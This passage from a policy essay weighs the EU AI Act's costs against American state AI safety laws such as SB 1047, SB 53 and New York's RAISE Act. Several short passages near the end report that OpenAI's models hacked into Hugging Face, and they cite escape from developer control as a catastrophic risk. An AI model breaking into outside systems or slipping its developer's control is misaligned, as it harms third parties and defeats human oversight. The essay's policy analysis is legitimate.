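One provision gives established companies an advantage. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly, while a start-up that launches a competing tool in 2028 has to comply from the first day. The advantage may not last long in software, where designs change often, but it is the kind of barrier to new companies that Shapiro had in mind.

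### What compliance might cost

The available cost figures come mainly from industry. DIGITALEUROPE, a digital industry trade association, estimates that a company of about 50 people developing an AI-based product would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year after that, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The initial cost is €6,400 to €12,000 per employee.

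The association's director general also put the total cost at €31bn. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) argued that makers of machines and medical devices already face costly rules and that there was "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight".

These are forecasts by a group that was lobbying to change the law, and the EU has since made some of the changes it sought. Machinery makers, for example, no longer face most of the Act's high-risk provisions directly. The estimates also concern AI in regulated products, so they are a poor guide to the costs of a software company selling a hiring tool.

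The main dispute is over how much of the cost the Act adds. A careful maker of medical devices would test and document its software without the Act, so a fair estimate should leave that work out. Csernatoni goes further and argues that serious developers already comply through their existing documentation and quality checks. That seems too optimistic, given that EU legislators found the burden heavier than they had expected. A reliable figure won't be possible until companies have gone through the compliance process.

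### Investment and missing products

Csernatoni reports that AI companies attracted $68 billion in venture capital in the United States in 2023, $15 billion in China and $8 billion in the EU. The Act's duties did not cause this gap, because the Act did not enter into force until August 2024. However, investors had known about the proposal since 2021, and some may have avoided the EU in anticipation of it.

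Like Bradford, Csernatoni mostly blames causes other than regulation, and adds dependence on foreign cloud companies to the list. But Csernatoni concedes to critics such as Shapiro that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts off founders and investors. If so, some of the damage could come from what people believe about the Act, and lobbyists who describe European law as hopeless for start-ups would be adding to it.

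Several companies have withheld AI products from Europe, but the best-known cases involve laws other than the AI Act. Google delayed its chatbot Bard in the EU in 2023 after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions under the GDPR. In 2024 Meta held back a model that could process images as well as text, and its complaint also concerned the GDPR, specifically the use of Europeans' data for training. Apple has blamed the DMA. In *Europe shows us what happens when bureaucrats win*, published by the conservative American outlet Blaze Media, Ross Marchand warned that Europeans might lose Apple's live translation and iPhone mirroring because the DMA makes Apple open its devices to other companies' software. Apple brought live translation through its AirPods to the EU in December 2025, about three months late.

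These delays support Shapiro's broader complaint that European rules deprive consumers of useful products, but they are not evidence against the AI Act. American legislators who want to learn from them should look at privacy and platform law.

Europeans in the industry disagree with each other. At the Amsterdam event, Davies also spoke to Alexandra Pinto Castellanos, who had studied at Stanford and founded the AI chip company HourSec. She preferred Europe and wanted privacy rules so that AI "doesn't get out of control". Parya Lotfi, a co-founder of the deepfake-detection company DuckDuckGoose, said that EU privacy law limits the data available for training, so her company built systems that need less of it. Both founders were talking mainly about data protection.

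Europeans as well as American lobbyists have criticized the AI Act. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence” under EU AI act* describes a 2023 warning from GitHub, Hugging Face and others that the draft would harm open-source development. It also reports that France, Germany and Italy jointly called for "mandatory self-regulation" that November, less than two weeks after Shapiro's Senate statement. More recently, Vittorio Colao, a former head of Vodafone who now works for the investment firm General Atlantic, called the Act "too complicated to implement". Constantin (2026) reports in *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright* that he thought the omnibus had not simplified European rules enough, but expected good AI start-ups to find capital.

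### Why nobody can measure the Act's effect yet

Economists cannot yet make the before-and-after comparisons for the AI Act that they made for the GDPR, because the high-risk duties are still a year away. The general-purpose duties have applied since August 2025, but they also bind American developers who sell in Europe, so the United States is not an unaffected comparison group. A few very large funding rounds for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can also obscure any effect of European law on investment totals.

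From about 2028, researchers will be able to run a better test by repeating the comparison that Jin and colleagues made for the GDPR, with start-ups that sell hiring or credit tools as the exposed group. If the Act does what Shapiro fears, that group should fall behind in Europe. The test would still miss founders who gave up on such products years earlier because they expected the law.

### Europe's partial retreat

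Critics of the Act can fairly treat the omnibus as a concession. The EU postponed the most demanding part of the law, admitted that the burden was too heavy, and extended relief to more small companies, the firms for which Shapiro had predicted trouble. But it did not accept his wider argument. The structure of the Act is intact, the rules for general-purpose models started on time, and the list of banned uses has grown.

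Others think that Europe should not have retreated at all. In late 2025, Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, wrote on the blog of his company, TeachPrivacy, that it was "magical thinking" to expect AI companies to appear once the EU weakened the GDPR and the AI Act. Like Bradford, whose article he recommends, he does not blame regulation for Europe's lack of large technology companies. He adds that looser rules would reduce valuable innovation in making products safer and more private. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* argues that these companies stand to gain from the retreat while the public bears the risk.

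Solove also has a business interest, since his company sells privacy training, and his prediction is no better tested than Shapiro's. His argument about the causes of the gap is stronger, because the gap was already wide before the Act existed. His objection to the delay itself is less persuasive, because enforcing the high-risk duties in August 2026 would have meant punishing companies for failing to meet requirements that the EU had not finished explaining. The omnibus will not show which of them is right about lighter regulation, because for most high-risk systems it only changes the date. A start-up that begins work on a hiring tool today still has to plan to comply by December 2027.

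## How the European example is used against American AI safety laws

Americans have cited the AI Act in their own debate since about 2023, although nobody can yet measure its effects on Europe. Shapiro has fought several state bills on AI safety, but his main letters and statements about them do not mention Europe, even though he has written op-eds about EU regulation. Other people at CTA do compare the bills to European rules, as do several groups that share its aims.

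### What Shapiro and CTA wrote

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent the most powerful AI models from causing catastrophes. In a letter dated August 30, 2024, CTA and the Software & Information Industry Association asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They argued that developers could not foresee every way people might misuse a model, that there were not yet standards for measuring such risks, and that the bill would "inevitably lead innovators to consider doing business elsewhere".

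Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. In *CTA Statement on Governor Newsom Veto of AI Bill SB 1047* (2024), Shapiro praised the decision and asked for a national framework in place of "a confusing patchwork of state-level AI bills". The industry uses "patchwork" to mean differing state laws that a company must comply with at the same time.

The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025. In CTA's letter of August 12, 2025, Shapiro and Fabrizio asked Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills. Their main complaint about SB 53 was a newly added requirement for audits by outside firms. They also warned that signing any of the five would probably lower California's place in CTA's ranking of states.

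Shapiro's October 2025 Washington Examiner op-ed, *Trump gets it right on AI*, is about winning the "AI race" and avoiding 50 sets of state laws. In December 2025, he welcomed President Trump's order on preemption, which means overriding state laws with federal law or policy. In that statement, *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says*, he bases his argument on China and the patchwork of state laws, as he does in his June 24, 2025, letter to Senate leaders.

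CTA has kept to the same themes in 2026. In January, Shapiro and Fabrizio signed a statement to a House subcommittee calling for an end to the patchwork. In March, CTA praised the White House's proposed legislation in *One Nation, One Rulebook* (2026) and warned that China was moving fast. Neither statement mentions Europe.

In May 2025, three leaders of the CTA's Entrepreneur Council wrote to the Speaker of the House to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. They claimed that Europe's AI rules "have already stifled innovation". At the time, the only parts of the AI Act that applied were its bans on certain uses of AI and a duty to teach staff about AI.

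Fabrizio went further in testimony to a House subcommittee in September. *Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio* (2025) has a passage headed "Europe's Regulatory Overreach — A Cautionary Tale", and a few lines later she asked for the same moratorium. As evidence, she said companies were withholding features from Europeans, though the best-known cases involved privacy and platform law.

Shapiro presumably agrees with his colleagues, since he led CTA when they wrote these things and had told the Senate in 2023 that the EU was an undesirable extreme. But he did not himself write that SB 53 would make California like Europe.

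### Who draws the link

Adam Kovacevich, who founded the tech-industry group Chamber of Progress, made the argument early. Just after the European Parliament passed its version of the AI Act, he told Congress in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Europe's tech economy was "a cautionary tale". His evidence was that none of the world's top twenty technology companies came from the EU. This is a variant of Shapiro's company count and has the same weakness as proof.

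The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applied the argument to state legislation. In *Don't let the states derail America's AI revolution* (2025), it described many state proposals as imitations of the AI Act and called Colorado's 2024 law "Euro-style". Thierer's *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025) quoted Representative Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as saying that America would lose its edge over China if it chose to "regulate like Europe or California regulates".

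Thierer attacked SB 1047 in the same filing, but he claimed European origins only for bills like Colorado's. Others are less careful about this distinction. The libertarian Foundation for Economic Education's *Don't Follow Europe by Over-Regulating AI* (2026) treats European AI policy as a single mistake, which it sums up as "regulate first, innovate later".

Magnus Brunner, the EU's commissioner for internal affairs, has also encouraged the comparison. He said he was "flattered" that SB 53 resembles the AI Act, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*.

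### What the laws require

SB 53 resembles the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but it has almost nothing in common with the Act's long list of duties for high-risk systems.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models trained with over 10^25 operations, unless they rebut the presumption of risk |
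| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit | Published safety framework, a report on each new model, protection for whistleblowers | Testing for and reducing risks, cybersecurity, documentation |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

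The law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* that SB 1047 imposed strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. The bill's final text required "reasonable care", a less demanding standard. The law firm Skadden noted in 2025 that SB 53 "does not create new liability" for harm.

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

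SB 53 also changed after CTA objected to it. Kilpatrick (2025), another law firm, points out that the signed law lacks the outside audits and "kill switch" of the 2024 proposals. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. CTA's August letter is a poor guide to the law Newsom signed on September 29, because that law no longer includes the audits CTA complained about most.

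### Does the European evidence carry over?

The best evidence for Shapiro's view of Europe comes from the GDPR, which binds small firms as well as large ones. By contrast, a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53, and even a start-up that trained a frontier model would be exempt from the heaviest duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Findings about app developers and early-stage ventures are therefore very weak evidence about the effects of rules for a few very large companies.

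The European example is more relevant as a warning about laws like Colorado's 2024 law. That law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire, and it put duties on the companies that use such systems as well as on those that build them. A start-up with a tool for ranking job applicants, which faces heavy duties under the AI Act, would have faced similar but lighter duties in Colorado.

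In his October 2025 op-ed, Shapiro wrote that Colorado's law would make "large AI platforms" test for "every possible harmful use". That resembles CTA's complaint about SB 1047 more than it describes the Colorado law, which is about discrimination. He was more accurate in noting that legislators had already postponed the law by five months because it was so hard to apply, much as the EU later did with its high-risk rules.

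Industry replies that small firms suffer indirectly when the law burdens the developers they depend on. Many start-ups build on open models, which anyone can download and modify. If the original developer might have to pay for what a stranger does with a modified copy, it may stop releasing the model. CTA and its co-signatory argued that SB 1047 would "effectively prohibit" developers from releasing adaptable models. The Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024), an editorial in favour of regulation, reports the same fear among investors and researchers.

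NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, added that no entrepreneur would build on a model that a regulator could order to be shut down. In *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point* (2024), Sunny Gandhi of the youth group Encode Justice answered critics of the bill by stressing that it was aimed at the most powerful models. This does not fully answer the objection about open models, since start-ups may want to build on the most powerful ones. The final bill limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's own control, which would have spared most users of open models from NetChoice's scenario. The worry about liability was more serious than the one about shutdowns.

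The reply is much weaker against SB 53. The law does not require a kill switch or create new liability. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report safety incidents, which seems unlikely to stop a company from releasing an open model.

### Have developers left California?

Opponents of California's AI safety bills warned that they would hurt the state. Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would leave and take their tax revenue with them, and Shapiro and Fabrizio wrote that the audits in SB 53 would "drive innovation out of California".

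SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and there seems to be no published evidence on whether it has made companies leave California. Such evidence would be difficult to collect because companies move for many reasons, including taxes and housing costs. Thierer's own objection that SB 1047 would have reached developers outside California also makes the prediction doubtful. If he was right, a developer could not have escaped the bill by moving.

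The one clear sign from a large developer suggests that SB 53 is not driving companies away. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. OpenAI had an obvious reason to look responsible that month, since its models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, but companies rarely ask to strengthen a law that is driving them away.

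### The harms on the other side

CTA and its allies discuss what safety laws would cost but say little about what they might prevent. SB 53 targets "catastrophic risks", which Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as AI-assisted weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. If a law lowered the yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster from 3 percent to 2 percent, it would prevent about $10 million in expected damage a year, not counting deaths. Nobody knows the real figures, but critics cannot show that a law's costs outweigh its benefits without accounting for the harm it might prevent.

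In August 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 partly because of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that such risks have since become "serious, documented concerns". They also concede that acting early can lock in bad policy. They favor SB 53 as a solution because it makes companies produce the evidence that later laws will need.

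The law has not done this very well so far. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state found that the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Wiener now says that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would at least have applied, since it required a safety plan before training began. It is unclear whether such a plan would have kept the models contained.

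Enforcement is uncertain too. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes this as a possible violation of SB 53. Critics of the law could use cases like these to argue that it may achieve little, which is a better objection than the European one.

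### What CTA wants instead

CTA does not oppose all regulation of AI. The framework Shapiro offered the Senate in 2023 builds on a voluntary guide to managing AI risks published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework includes a safe harbour, or legal protection, for self-certified companies.

CTA repeated the idea in comments to the White House in October 2025, asking that organisations following NIST's guidance be "deemed compliant". In the same document, it asked the administration to rewrite that guidance, partly because state legislators had begun to use it as a baseline. The two requests are connected because how much a safe harbour protects the public depends on how demanding the standard is.

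Shapiro also wants a federal privacy law that overrides state ones, and CTA's policy agenda still includes one. He told the Senate that going without it would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, a forecast he took from ITIF. He added that 50 different state laws would leave the United States at a disadvantage "as other nations enact comprehensive privacy laws". The best-known law of that kind is the GDPR, so he was briefly treating Europe's single privacy law as a strength in the same statement in which he criticised European data rules.

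Brunner makes the same point about AI. "We have one AI Act for 450 million people," he told Axios, while in the United States each state can pass its own law. He overstates Europe's uniformity, since Draghi found that national authorities interpret the same EU laws differently. But a company that complies with the AI Act in Ireland does not face a separate AI Act in Spain, and Shapiro asks Congress for the same uniformity. He can answer that a single heavy law is worse than a single light one. That is a fair answer, but the argument he uses most, that a patchwork of state laws is harmful, still favours Europe.

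The patchwork argument is open to question. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have coped with local rules. Complying with different state laws could still be costly for small firms that sell hiring tools in many states, but the cost to frontier developers is modest because the states have been copying each other.

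Lawsuits are another difficulty for Shapiro. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's work on technology, said in September 2026 that Europe regulates in advance, while in America the rules "are often coming with the court cases". Stan gives the example of Meta, which settled with 51 attorneys general in August and agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day.

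A country can manage with fewer rules in advance if its courts deal with harm afterwards. Shapiro partly accepts this. He told the Senate that existing product liability law could handle AI and that courts had coped with new technologies before. But he also asked Congress to protect AI companies from "frivolous and unfounded lawsuits", and CTA has since asked for a defence against liability for companies that follow recognised standards, and for a privacy law that individuals cannot enforce in court. Each request may be reasonable by itself, but together they would make it harder to hold companies to account in court, which is the American substitute for the European rules that CTA argues against adopting.

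### Where things stand in December 2026

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, now have laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it now has the same $500 million revenue threshold and much lower fines, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's financial regulator can still add its own rules, so the two laws may diverge again. Colorado has also revised its law.

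Congress has tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. House Republicans then failed to get it into the annual defence bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that their draft would also require audits of the leading AI labs twice a year. CTA had called the audits in SB 53 unworkable ten months earlier, but it did not publicly object to these. Fabrizio said in *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration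 on AI Policy* (2026) that the draft "helps advance the conversation", which is well short of an endorsement. Still, CTA's response suggests that it minds audits less when they come with preemption.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) published a letter asking Congress for "a strong federal floor" that states could build on, which is the opposite of what CTA wants. The law firm WilmerHale notes in "The 2026 Midterms and AI" that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Supporters of preemption will therefore probably have to offer stronger federal rules in exchange.

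Some of the companies that AI safety laws would regulate now ask for such rules. In his November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training. This goes far beyond SB 53. Strict rules may burden an established lab less than a newcomer, so his support does not prove that they are harmless to competition. But it is hard to reconcile with CTA's claim in 2024 that SB 1047 would force companies at the forefront of AI "to attempt the impossible".
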